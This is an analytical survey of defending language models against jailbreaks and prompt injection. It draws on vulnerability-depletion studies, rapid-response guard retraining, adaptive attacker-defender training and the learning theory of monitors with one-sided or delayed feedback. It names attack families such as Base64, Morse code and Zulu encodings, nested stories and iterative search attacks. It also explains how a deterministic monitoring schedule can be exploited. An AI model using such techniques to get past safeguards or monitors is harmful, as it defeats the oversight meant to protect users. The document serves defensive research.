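Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for this decline in the May 2003 edition of ICAT, NIST's index of vulnerabilities. The table gives the trend for four programs. A slope of −0.31 means the number of flaws found per quarter fell by about 0.31 each quarter. The last column is the probability of seeing a trend at least as strong as the one observed, in either direction, if the true rate were constant.

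| Program | Released | Flaws | Slope | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of these trends is statistically significant. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software and, for 1997 to 2000, found a clear decline only for 1999. He could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that years of finding and fixing flaws had not noticeably reduced the supply.

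Finding little evidence of depletion is weaker than showing that flaws were found at a constant rate. The two programs with the steepest declines also had the fewest flaws and no more than about three years of records, so real depletion could have gone unnoticed. On the other hand, people who report flaws often check only recent versions, which makes old flaws look newer and exaggerates any decline. Rescorla found little evidence of depletion despite this bias.

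Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, used better data on a single system, OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long made security a priority and had kept a public record of every change to the code. They traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the version that introduced each one, and found that 87 (62%) were already in the first version they studied.

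Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of how reports slow down as flaws get fixed, and only one fitted the data acceptably. Under that model, the rate fell from one old flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. By then people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. If people searched equally hard throughout, the effort needed to find an old flaw roughly doubled in seven and a half years.

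Depletion was slow as well as incomplete. Half of the old flaws found in the study took more than 2.6 years to find, and counting flaws still hidden at the end would raise that figure. Ozment had earlier used a smaller data set to predict faster depletion in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but he later added a note to that paper saying that depletion started later and proceeded more slowly in the larger data set.

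Developers also kept adding flaws. In Ozment and Schechter's counts by release, reports of old flaws fell from 55 over the first seven releases to 29 over the last seven, but reports of flaws in newer code rose from 18 to 31, so the total fell only from 73 to 60. A defender who keeps changing the system can therefore fix the original flaws and still face nearly as many as before. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

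All these studies count reports without measuring how hard people looked, which can vary greatly. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean fewer flaws or fewer people working on them. More attention can also lead to more discoveries, as in the case of the encryption library OpenSSL. After the serious Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, the project tripled its monthly code changes, and by the end of 2016 developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL probably did not become less safe in those years, since its code also became much simpler.

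### When two people find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Rescorla puts this as a choice between disclosing a flaw, so that users can install a fix, and keeping quiet about it. Disclosure also tells attackers about the flaw while many users haven't yet installed the fix. Let *C*ₚᵤᵦ be the cost of the break-ins that follow, and *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ the extra cost if attackers find the flaw first and exploit it secretly for a while. If *p* is the probability that an attacker rediscovers a flaw nobody disclosed, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

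*p*(*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ.

If secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, *p* must exceed 80% for a fix to be worthwhile. A fix is much easier to justify for a company that runs its own filter or language model, because it can update the one copy that everyone uses. There is almost no period when attackers know about the weakness and users are still exposed, so *C*ₚᵤᵦ is close to zero, and a fix that works is worthwhile even if rediscovery is unlikely.

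The same probability helps estimate how many flaws remain. If one searcher finds 50 flaws, and another working independently finds 20, including 10 that the first also found, then the first has probably found about half of all the flaws, and the total is about 100. If the pool were very large, the two searchers would rarely find the same flaw. A critic of Rescorla's paper objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very often ones that others were likely to find too. Rescorla (2004) replied on the same mailing list that how often people independently rediscover flaws was an open question that nobody had studied enough.

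AI tools that search code for flaws may have raised the rate of rediscovery. OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified vulnerable patterns corresponding to four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a widely used network program, fixed in a 2026 release. With only six flaws from one program, the true share of others' finds that the tool would also identify could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Searchers also tend to find the easiest flaws first, so overlap among those makes the pool of remaining flaws look smaller than it is.

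A high overlap could mean that AI tools are using up a limited stock of flaws, or that the tools are similar and miss the same things, in which case a better tool would find new flaws. Ozment and Schechter's estimate of 42 remaining flaws has the same weakness, since it assumes people will keep searching as they did between 1998 and 2005. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need several years of reports on unchanged code and a record of how much searching each tool did. Until then, the case that AI tools are depleting flaws rests mostly on older data, from when flaws were found more slowly.

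### Old jailbreaks and new ones

An early study, *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024), tested separately whether known jailbreaks still worked and whether new ones could be found. Takemoto used three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, then a model behind ChatGPT, and 390 questions that OpenAI's policy said it should not answer. For each question, Takemoto tried 24 jailbreaks that people had written by hand and shared online, and counted a success if at least one worked. Takemoto also ran a new automated search against each version, with at most 25 attempts per question.

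| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with existing handwritten jailbreaks | Success with a fresh search |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 77.2% | over 80% |
| June 2023 | 66.1% | over 80% |
| November 2023 | 51.3% | 81.0% |

The success rate of the handwritten jailbreaks fell by a third in eight months, while that of the fresh search barely fell. Takemoto attributes the decline to measures the developer took, such as blocking known prompts, but general changes in training could have had the same effect.

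The old jailbreaks had lost more of their effectiveness than the table suggests. When Takemoto asked the November version each question up to 25 times without a jailbreak, it answered 34.4% of them at least once. The handwritten jailbreaks raised this by only 17 percentage points, and the fresh search raised it by 47. Many of the questions were also fairly harmless, such as requests for legal or financial advice. For questions about illegal activity, the November version never answered without a jailbreak, while the handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 10% of the time and the fresh search 60%.

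A simple defense, reminding the model to answer responsibly, had a similarly uneven effect. It cut the success rate of the handwritten jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, but cut the fresh search's success rate only from 81.0% to 75.4%. A defender who tested only with the old jailbreaks would have thought the reminder much more useful than it was.

These GPT-3.5 results are now dated, but the gap between old and new attacks reappeared in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues used tailored attacks to beat most of the published defenses they tested. Attackers could still find new attacks then, at least if they were skilled and had time to adapt.

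Neither result shows whether new attacks are getting harder to find. Takemoto's search needed an average of 4.1 attempts per success against the November version, but there is no comparable figure for March or June. The success rate can stay above 80% while the number of attempts per success rises tenfold, as long as the attacker can make enough attempts. A defender who patches after every loss therefore learns more from how many attempts or hours an attacker needs for the next success than from the share of attacks that eventually succeed.

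## Rapid response to jailbreaks of language models

Even if attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, a developer can limit the damage by blocking each one soon after its first use. In November 2024 Peng and colleagues proposed this as a general strategy, which they called rapid response. The developer watches for jailbreaks after deployment and, on finding one, quickly updates the safeguards to block the whole attack family. They argued that attempts to build a fixed defense against every attack kept failing. Attackers had publicly broken even the best such defenses within hours of release, and a decade of work on a similar problem in image recognition had produced little progress.

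How well rapid response works depends on how much of a family the developer can block after seeing a single member.

### From one jailbreak to a retrained guard

The best-performing version of rapid response in the study works in four steps:

1. A slow, careful check of past conversations finds an answer that the model should have refused. The prompt that produced it becomes the example.
2. A language model reads the example, summarizes its strategy, and writes many new prompts that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and they made 1,000 attempts at it per family.
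3. The developer retrains the guard model on the example, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer resets the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless prompts as before, and redeploys it.

The variants matter because a single example gives the guard very little information about which features to react to. A guard given one disguised request for a stolen password could learn to block the disguise, the word "password" or just that exact text. When the variants use the same disguise for different requests, the guard can learn that the disguise is the common element.

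Peng and colleagues tested this by retraining the guard on one example per family with different numbers of variants. When they repeated the example many times instead of adding variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. With the full set of variants, the rate was about 1.3%. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would need 6 tries for an even chance of getting through at the 12% rate and 53 at the 1.3% rate.

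More capable models also wrote somewhat more useful variants. Using the strongest model tested (405 billion parameters) instead of the weakest (8 billion) cut the attack success rate against the retrained guard by about 40%, though not every increase in capability helped. Writing more variants helped much more.

### One example from each of six families

The full experiment covered six attack families and three target models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, and Mistral 7B. Some families work in a single message, for instance by encoding the request or wrapping it in a coding task, while another leads up to the request over a whole conversation. For each family, Peng and colleagues prepared attacks of the observed kind and altered attacks that the defense had never seen, such as the Morse code version of the encoding attack. Each set covered 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between sets.

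They compared five ways to update the defense:

- retrain the guard model, as above;
- have a language model write text-matching patterns that catch the known jailbreaks;
- train a small, simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts;
- show the existing guard the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it judges a prompt;
- add a sentence to users' prompts that reminds the target model of its principles.

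Retraining the guard worked best. After one example per family, it cut the success rate of attacks of the observed kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered attacks by a factor of more than 15. Text patterns cut the success rate of the observed kind by a factor of more than 15 after one example, but lost much more of their effect on altered attacks. Spammers exploited the same weakness when they got around rules by splitting words differently.

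The two reductions also imply that most of the remaining 1.3% success rate comes from altered attacks. Even if every attack of the observed kind had succeeded before the update, at most about 0.4% would succeed afterward. Since the two test sets are the same size, the success rate on altered attacks must be above 2%. An attacker who reads about the update and slightly alters the prompt is therefore several times as likely to succeed as one who repeats the old prompt.

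### What the update did to harmless requests

All five methods increased refusals of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real user messages to ChatGPT, after filtering out the inappropriate ones. The increase was smallest for the retrained guard, partly because they had chosen its threshold to hold the refusal rate steady. They considered all five increases acceptable.

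They also caution that some of the apparent improvement in telling jailbreaks from ordinary messages may come from learning what WildChat messages look like. The original guard had probably never trained on WildChat, while the updates used harmless prompts from it.

WildChat also can't show much about the users a patch is most likely to hurt, those whose harmless requests look like the blocked attack. The variants make this risk worse, because the language model writing them often failed to produce a proper jailbreak. In one case it was supposed to use the style of a known jailbreak to ask how to build a bomb, and instead asked how to build a device that warns the neighborhood of an emergency. The guard still trained on this as an example of a jailbreak. Training on harmless requests labeled as attacks teaches the guard to block a jailbreak's format whatever the request.

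*DARWIN*, a 2026 system that trains a guard against an automated attacker, tests how to keep the guard from blocking harmless prompts. Its developers disguise harmless prompts as well as harmful ones and train the guard to let the harmless ones through. Of the 500 examples in each training round, 450 are harmless, and half of those are disguised. The final guard let through 98.8% of a set of everyday reasoning questions and 80.0% of a harder set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. When the harmless prompts were left undisguised in training, these figures fell to 81.5% and 59.0%. Without any harmless examples, they fell to 58.2% and 25.0%. Both of these versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one, so choosing by attack success alone would have favored the guard that blocked the most harmless prompts.

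### One move by the defender

Peng and colleagues built their test sets once, as part of the benchmark, and describe no step in which an attacker studies the updated guard and searches again. The attackers move first, the defender sees one example of each attack and updates, and then the attackers' remaining prompts arrive unchanged. The test measures how well a patch generalizes, but not how attackers would respond in the next round of the game. The spam filter competitions had the same limitation because they replayed recorded mail.

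Peng and colleagues fitted at least one of the attacks to the old guard, Llama Guard 2. The standard version of that attack, which fills a prompt with examples of harmful answers, never got past the guard, so they modified it until it did. A real attacker would have the same reason to modify it again after the update. At least two of the six attacks work by revising a prompt in response to the model's answers, so the researchers could have rerun them from scratch against the updated guard with the same number of tries.

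The altered attacks are meant to represent the attacker's next move, but the researchers chose them in advance, and the average success rate over them can be far from what an attacker who searches for a working attack would achieve. Suppose a patch completely stops nine of ten possible alterations and misses the tenth. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries the alterations one after another finds the one that works within ten tries and then succeeds every time. The benchmark would show a tenfold reduction in attack success, even though the patch delayed this attacker by at most nine failed messages.

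So the 15-fold figure is an upper limit on what the update would achieve against attackers who adapt, but it may be roughly accurate for the many who don't. Many spammers kept using tricks that every filter already detected, and people who copy jailbreaks from the internet without understanding them would probably do much the same.

### Guards that keep updating

Later work added more rounds. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) started from a practical problem at the toll road company Transurban, which had replaced a menu-driven customer service assistant with one based on a language model, so users could now type anything. The researchers found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain English, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests when they were disguised in three different ways.

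Their guard detects unfamiliar prompts without needing to see a harmful answer. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how far this is from the typical safe prompt and the typical unsafe prompt in its training data. If the prompt is farther from both than 99% of the training prompts were, the guard flags it and is trained on it. In a test, this method found 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were disguised. Because the guard only has to detect that a prompt is unfamiliar, the developer can in principle update it before any jailbreak succeeds.

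To imitate a sequence of new attacks, Yang and colleagues arranged ten kinds of jailbreak into waves. In each wave, the guard trained on about 50 prompts, one at a time, and the researchers tested it on 50 others of the same kind. The guard typically reached its best performance after two prompts, while Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed four. The slowest kinds took up to 38 prompts. Attacks built on a fixed script were the easiest to learn, and requests in Zulu or in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, were the hardest.

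The results depend on some favorable conditions. The attack prompts existed before the test began, so no attacker responded to any update. The waves contained only jailbreaks that the detector had already flagged, so the 58 it missed were absent from both the training and the test. Every unfamiliar prompt in the updates was also an attack. In deployment, a customer writing in Zulu about a toll bill is unfamiliar to a guard trained on English, and if the developer treats everything unfamiliar as an attack, the guard will learn to block this customer. The guard's score on ordinary prompts, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, stayed at about 85%, but it doesn't measure this problem because all of those prompts came from the same source as the original training data.

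For the main test, the researchers reset the guard to the same starting point before each wave, so it did not need to retain what it had learned from earlier waves. In a separate test, they updated one guard on all ten kinds of attack in a row, and it blocked every test prompt of each kind. They conclude that the guard keeps what it learned earlier. But as they describe the procedure, they tested it on each kind after training on that kind, which leaves open whether it would still stop the first kind after learning the tenth. Spam filters have lost old protection in this way, as SpamAssassin's 2009 release did.

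A defense can also update without retraining. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that keeps an initially empty list of written rules alongside the model. After each answer, a language model acting as judge rates the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or more, the system counts the attack as successful and prompts the model to write a rule that describes the attack's form but not its subject. One rule, for instance, is to refuse requests that use stories nested inside stories to get harmful instructions. For each new prompt, the system finds at most two rules that fit the prompt's form and decides whether to refuse, answer cautiously or answer normally.

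Hu and Hooi sent harmful prompts in batches of 20, one attack family at a time, and their success rates include attacks that succeeded before any rule existed. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, success fell to nearly zero after the first batch for all four families. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the family that succeeded most often without a defense fell from 58.0% to 1.9% over the whole sequence. The defense triples the number of language model calls per message and makes answers about 43% slower.

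The attack prompts came in a fixed order and didn't depend on the rules, so this experiment again shows how quickly a defender learns to block attackers who don't respond to the defense. Hu and Hooi also say that the defense remained effective against an attack that combines several disguises to avoid matching any rule, but they give no figures for it.

Learning rules also made the system refuse more harmless prompts. On a set of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, it refused 3.6% with an empty list of rules and 9.6% after learning rules for all four families. Hu and Hooi blame the step that labels each prompt's form, which mistakes these prompts for attacks, rather than the growth of the list. But while the list was empty, a mislabeled prompt had no rules to trigger. Each new rule is another chance for a mistake, so the refusal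 rate could keep rising as the list grows beyond four families.

### Letting the attacker respond

In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) tested their defense against attacks that search for a working prompt while the defense is running. These attacks send a prompt, use the refusal to revise it and try again. One makes up to 20 attempts per request and another up to 40.

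The defense is a small model that rewrites every prompt before the main model sees it. Its developers first trained it to recover the plain request from a disguised one. They then rewarded it when the main model refused rewritten harmful requests and gave good answers to rewritten harmless ones. During use, the system treats every prompt that the main model refuses as harmful, and every five inputs it updates the rewriter to make refusal of similar prompts more likely.

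Unlike Peng's defender, which learns from successful attacks, this one learns from failed ones. If an attacker needs many tries, the defender sees many failed attempts and can patch before one succeeds. How many it sees depends on how strong the defense already is. The *DARWIN* attacker needed an average of 18.4 queries per request against GPT-5.5, but only 2.7 against Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model. At 2.7 queries per request, a defense that updates every five inputs would usually update too late.

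An attacker's successive prompts closely resemble each other, so repeated updates could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues split each update into a part that points the same way as recent updates and a part that is new. They keep all of the new part and only 1% of the repeated part. They tested four training safeguards by removing them one at a time, and removing this one made the largest difference.

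The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers counted successes by using Llama Guard to judge the model's answers.

| Attack | No defense | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter updated during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 92% | 56% | 30% |
| AutoDAN | 91% | 51% | 33% |
| PAIR | 98% | 61% | 31% |
| TAP | 91% | 45% | 32% |
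| LLMStinger | 99% | 62% | 36% |

Updating the rewriter lowers the average attack success rate from 55% to 32%. This is a much better test than a replay of old prompts, because the attackers could react to the defended model and the attack method being tested had been left out of the rewriter's initial training. The improvement is also much smaller than in the replay tests of Peng and colleagues and of Hu and Hooi, where a few percent of requests or less still got through. The studies used different models, attacks and judges, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of letting attackers respond, but the theory does predict a gap in this direction.

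The attackers in this test respond only to the answers they get. They don't know that the defense learns from refusals and don't try to exploit this. Anyone can cause a refusal, so strangers can poison a guard that trains on what they send.

The researchers used perplexity, where lower is better, to measure how closely the main model's answers to harmless prompts matched good human answers. Rewriting improved the score for all three models tested, probably because the rewritten prompts were clearer. Updating during use reversed a little of that gain, raising perplexity by 0.2 points for each model, on scores of about 6 to 7. Perplexity doesn't measure wrongful refusals, which one would expect from a system that treats every refusal as evidence of an attack. The researchers limited this risk by mixing old harmless examples into the updates.

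### Twenty rounds against a growing attacker

*DARWIN* comes closest to a repeated game. Its guard starts as a copy of Qwen3Guard and trains for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker disguises prompts and tries each up to 20 times against the current guard, stopping once an attempt gets past it. The guard then trains on the results, while the attacker adds strategies to its pool, which grows from 50 to 200 during training.

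The study compared this with versions trained on the same amount of data but with a weaker attacker. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the guard wrongly labeled safe, averaged over nine public test sets.

| Source of the training attacks | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard as released) | 15.3% |
| One fixed set, written by the final attacker | 10.4% |
| New attacks each round from a pool frozen at 100 strategies | 9.7% |
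| New attacks each round from a pool frozen at 200 strategies | 7.5% |
| Growing pool that ignores the guard's responses | 8.3% |
| Growing pool that responds to the guard | 5.0% |

A guard trained on a fixed set of attacks, even attacks by the strongest version of the attacker, missed twice as many as one trained against an attacker that kept responding. So a defender with a given number of training examples does better to spread them over many rounds, each with new attacks aimed at the latest guard.

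The attacker also kept improving against fixed guards. Once its pool had reached 150 strategies, it got 84% of requests past the guard saved at the 50-strategy stage, with up to 60 tries per request. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, so training didn't just move the weakness elsewhere, as it would in the game with two filters. But new attacks still got through guards trained on all the earlier ones.

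For a real deployment, the guard's performance against attackers unlike the one it trained with matters most. To test this, the researchers held back 30 strategies, chosen to work by different mechanisms from those in training, and used them to disguise 100 harmful requests. The guard from the 50-strategy stage let 54% of these through, and the final guard let through 26%. A guard trained without feedback from its own responses let through 38%, and one trained against the original 50 strategies throughout let through 49%.

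Training therefore halved the success rate of unfamiliar attacks, but a quarter of them still worked. That figure is a low estimate, because the researchers wrote the attacks once and never adjusted them to the guard. Defenders trained this way can do far worse against an attacker that adjusts. The *DARWIN* attacker was tested on four released models from two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, which had also trained an attacker and a defender against each other. It succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests, with an average of between 3 and 21 tries. Learning to resist the attackers they trained with did little to protect these models from a new one. Those projects trained the language model itself instead of a separate guard, so their results may not carry over fully to *DARWIN*'s own guard, which has not yet been tested against an adaptive attacker from outside its own project.

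### Rehearsing before real attackers arrive

Companies have built rapid response into products. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4. They are aimed mainly at people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's report on these safeguards describes classifiers that check conversations in real time, monitoring that looks for jailbreaks afterward, and a process for improving the defenses when a jailbreak is found. One method is to generate synthetic jailbreaks that resemble the new one and train a new classifier on them. This is essentially Peng's pipeline, and Peng was working at Anthropic. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could do great harm, so it can only be a backup here.

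Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the attacker doesn't need to be the user. OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email and wait for the agent to read them. In December 2025 OpenAI described a loop for finding and patching such attacks. It trained a language model to act as the attacker, rewarding it for injections that worked. This model tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent and revises it based on the agent's response. When an injection works, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and strengthens the surrounding safeguards, then ships the update.

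Rehearsal changes the order of moves for every attack the internal attacker finds. In ordinary rapid response, the defender patches a new attack after losing a round to it. With rehearsal, the defender loses that round in a simulator, where the loss does no harm, and has the patch in place before anyone outside tries the attack. Rehearsal also allows many more rounds than monthly updates after real incidents would. For example, *DARWIN* ran 20 in a single experiment.

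Suppose that over the next year real attackers would find 40 techniques, and one patch would stop each. Without rehearsal, the company loses 40 rounds. If the internal attacker finds 30 of the 40 first, the company loses 10. If it instead finds 200 techniques that real attackers would never find, the company still loses 40. The value of rehearsal depends on the overlap between what the internal attacker finds and what real attackers find, just as the value of fixing an undisclosed software flaw depends on the chance that someone else would have discovered it.

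A company has some advantages in creating this overlap. Its internal attacker can keep trying without having its account closed, and it can see the agent's internal reasoning, which outsiders can't. The company may therefore find attacks before outsiders do. But a language model trained to find attacks tends to return to the kinds that have been rewarded, and the defender then trains mostly on those. The results against the LSA and MAGIC defenders suggest that this narrowing can be severe. Using several internal attackers built in different ways should help, as should regularly bringing in human testers who haven't seen the automated attackers' findings.

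The simulator also limits what rehearsal can teach. Real web pages, email accounts and payment forms vary in ways that the simulator leaves out, so an injection that works only in real settings won't come up in training.

Rehearsal also ends when the company ships the product, and the deployed version is again a fixed target that outsiders can study. In the game with two filters, more rehearsal would teach the defender nothing new. Rehearsal lowers the loss only if each round of training adds protection without removing any. *DARWIN*'s later guards resisted the earlier attackers better, which is evidence that some of the gains last.

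A company can check how well its rehearsals anticipate real attacks by looking up, for each one it discovers, whether its internal attacker had already found the same technique. If the internal attacker had found the techniques used in 15 of the last 20 attacks, rehearsal is anticipating most of what outsiders do. This check tends to overestimate how well rehearsal works, though, because a company is more likely to notice attacks that resemble ones it has already seen.

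## Seeing attacks and answering them in time

A defender can patch only the attacks it knows about. The regret bound for multiplicative weights assumes that, after each attack and before the next one, the defender learns how each of its filters would have done. Real defenders often learn this late, and they never learn about some attacks.

### What a filter never finds out

Email users can report spam that reaches their inbox, but they often don't know when the filter blocks a legitimate message, so nobody corrects that mistake. A chatbot guard has the opposite problem. A wrongly refused user may complain, but an attacker who gets a jailbreak past the guard has no reason to report it.

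*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies one-sided feedback in a model that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced. A learner either tastes or discards each apple, and finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. It loses 1 for each rotten apple it tastes and 1 for each good apple it discards. For a chatbot monitor, tasting means inspecting a conversation, so the monitor loses 1 when it inspects a harmless conversation and 1 when it lets an attack through uninspected.

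The way out is to inspect a few random conversations that look harmless. Take a learner that, if it saw the right answer after every round, would raise at most *M*₊ false alarms and miss at most *M*₋ attacks. The defender inspects every conversation this learner flags, and also inspects each of the others with probability *p*. It corrects the learner only when an inspection shows that the learner was wrong. Over *T* conversations, the losses come from three places:

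- The learner raises at most *M*₊ false alarms.
- The spot checks cost at most *pT* inspections on average.
- After each of the learner's misses, attacks keep getting through until a spot check catches one, which takes 1/*p* attacks on average. At most *M*₋/*p* attacks therefore get through.

The sum *M*₊ + *pT* + *M*₋/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), which gives

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* · *M*₋).

Raman and colleagues credit this bound to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long.

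Suppose the defender has about a million filters (2²⁰), one of which is always right. With full feedback, halving makes at most 20 mistakes, so *M*₊ and *M*₋ are both at most 20. With one-sided feedback over a million conversations, the defender should spot-check 0.45% of them, and the bound rises from 20 to about 8,960. That is still less than 1% of the conversations, and the share falls as *T* grows.

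A missed attack usually costs much more than an inspection. If it costs as much as *c* inspections, the best *p* becomes √(*c* · *M*₋/*T*). For the same million conversations:

| Cost of a missed attack, in inspections | Share of unflagged conversations inspected | Spot checks | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% | 4,500 | 4,450 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 45,000 | 430 |
| 10,000 | 45% | 450,000 | 25 |

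In the last row, the defender reads almost half of all conversations and still misses 25 attacks. An automated reviewer makes it practical to read that many, but it makes mistakes. If it recognizes only half of the attacks it inspects, the number of missed attacks roughly doubles. If it can't recognize an attack family, it won't find those attacks however many conversations it inspects.

If its pool of filters is small, the defender can avoid misses altogether by inspecting every conversation flagged by at least one filter it has not yet refuted. The perfect filter is always among these, so no attack gets through, and every unnecessary inspection refutes at least one filter. With 1,024 filters, the defender makes at most 1,023 unnecessary inspections, however long the game lasts. With a million filters, it could make nearly a million, so spot checks are better.

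Raman and colleagues prove that with one-sided feedback, when some filter in the pool is always right, the expected number of mistakes can only stay constant, grow as √*T* or grow as *T*, depending on the pool. With full feedback, √*T* growth doesn't occur. Their example of such growth is an infinite pool in which each filter flags exactly one message. With full feedback, the defender makes one mistake and then knows the right filter. With one-sided feedback, the defender can't tell the dangerous message from any other without inspecting it, and inspecting every new message would mean too many mistakes on harmless ones.

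One-sided feedback matters much less when every filter sometimes fails. Raman and colleagues show that the best achievable regret is then between √(*LT*/8) and 3√(*LT* log *T*), where *L* is the Littlestone dimension. Regret already grows as √*T* with full feedback in this case, so one-sided feedback multiplies it by at most a slowly growing factor.

The spot checks have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) points out that an attacker who knows a deterministic learner's rule can simulate the whole game in advance. If a monitor inspects every 200th conversation, such an attacker can use the other 199. Random spot checks are also harder for an attacker to detect than a randomly chosen filter. An attacker can identify the running filter with one test message, but an inspection after the model has answered changes nothing the attacker can see, at least until the provider closes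 the account or ships a patch.

A provider that stores its conversations can also choose which to review next, instead of judging each as it arrives. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) analyzes a learner that can choose in this way, and counts a pool as learnable if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of items.

### When the answer comes late

When a defender sees an attack, it usually does so some time after the attack happens. If the defender plays one round an hour and the report on each round takes a day, the report on round 1 arrives after round 25, so the delay *d* is 24 rounds.

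Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, describe a solution they credit to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002). The defender runs *d* + 1 copies of its learning algorithm, here 25, and uses them in rotation. The first copy plays rounds 1, 26, 51 and so on, the second plays rounds 2, 27, 52 and so on. The report on a copy's last round arrives before its next turn, so each copy runs as if there were no delay.

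Each copy plays *T*/(*d* + 1) rounds. With multiplicative weights and *N* filters, its regret is at most √(*T* ln *N* / (2(*d* + 1))). The best single filter for the whole game can't do better on a copy's rounds than the filter that is best for those rounds alone, so the total regret is at most the sum over the copies:

(*d* + 1) · √(*T* ln *N* / (2(*d* + 1))) = √(*d* + 1) · √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

A delay of 24 rounds therefore multiplies the bound by √25 = 5. In the two-filter game over 1,000 rounds, the bound rises from 18.6 to 93, so the defender may suffer about 593 breaches instead of 519. The defender needs 25 times as many rounds to reach the same regret per round as without the delay.

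No algorithm can avoid the factor of 5. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin once every 25 rounds and repeats the chosen attack until the next toss. The defender learns nothing about a block of 25 rounds until the block is over, so it loses half the rounds on average. The game consists of 40 large rounds, and the better filter beats the defender by about 2.5 of them, or 63 ordinary rounds. Without a delay, the gap was 12.6 rounds.

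Delay does much less harm against attackers who don't react. If the attacker sends *b* every time, a defender who patches against the last attack loses 25 rounds with the delay instead of 1 without it, and none after that. Joulani and colleagues prove more generally that delay adds a term to the regret when attacks keep coming from the same unknown distribution, but multiplies the regret when an adversary chooses them. TREC's tests of spam filters with late labels used recorded mail, so spammers couldn't exploit the delay.

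Real reports don't all take the same time, so Joulani and colleagues use any copy that isn't waiting for a report and start a new one when all of them are waiting. The number of copies is then one more than the largest number of reports outstanding at once. If delays vary at random around an average of 24 rounds, their bound on that largest number is about 65 in a 1,000-round game, and the factor rises from 5 to at most 8.1.

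That result assumes the delays don't depend on what the defender does. Jailbreaks violate this assumption, because an attack the guard blocks produces a record immediately, while one that gets through may stay hidden for weeks. Some reports never arrive, and each missing one keeps a copy waiting forever. If a tenth of all rounds never produce a report, the number of copies grows in proportion to *T*, and the bound allows the defender in the two-filter game an extra loss of almost 19% of rounds, however long the game lasts. Random spot checks work better in that case because they limit how long an attack can stay unseen.

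The rotating copies are also wasteful, because each learns from only 1/25 of the record and the defender has to store all of them. Joulani and colleagues cite work showing that a single learner can do as well if it reacts more slowly to each report. But a defender can't assume its usual algorithm will keep its guarantee, since *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) notes that many algorithms designed for immediate feedback have none when feedback comes late.

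Another approach is to guess what the missing reports will contain. In *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025), the learner assumes that the latest payoffs it has seen have continued since. If every player learns this way, play changes slowly, the guess is usually good, and the bound on regret can grow as slowly as the fourth root of *T*. But an attacker has no reason to change slowly, and one who switches attacks just as the defender catches up makes the guess wrong every time.

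### Which side updates faster

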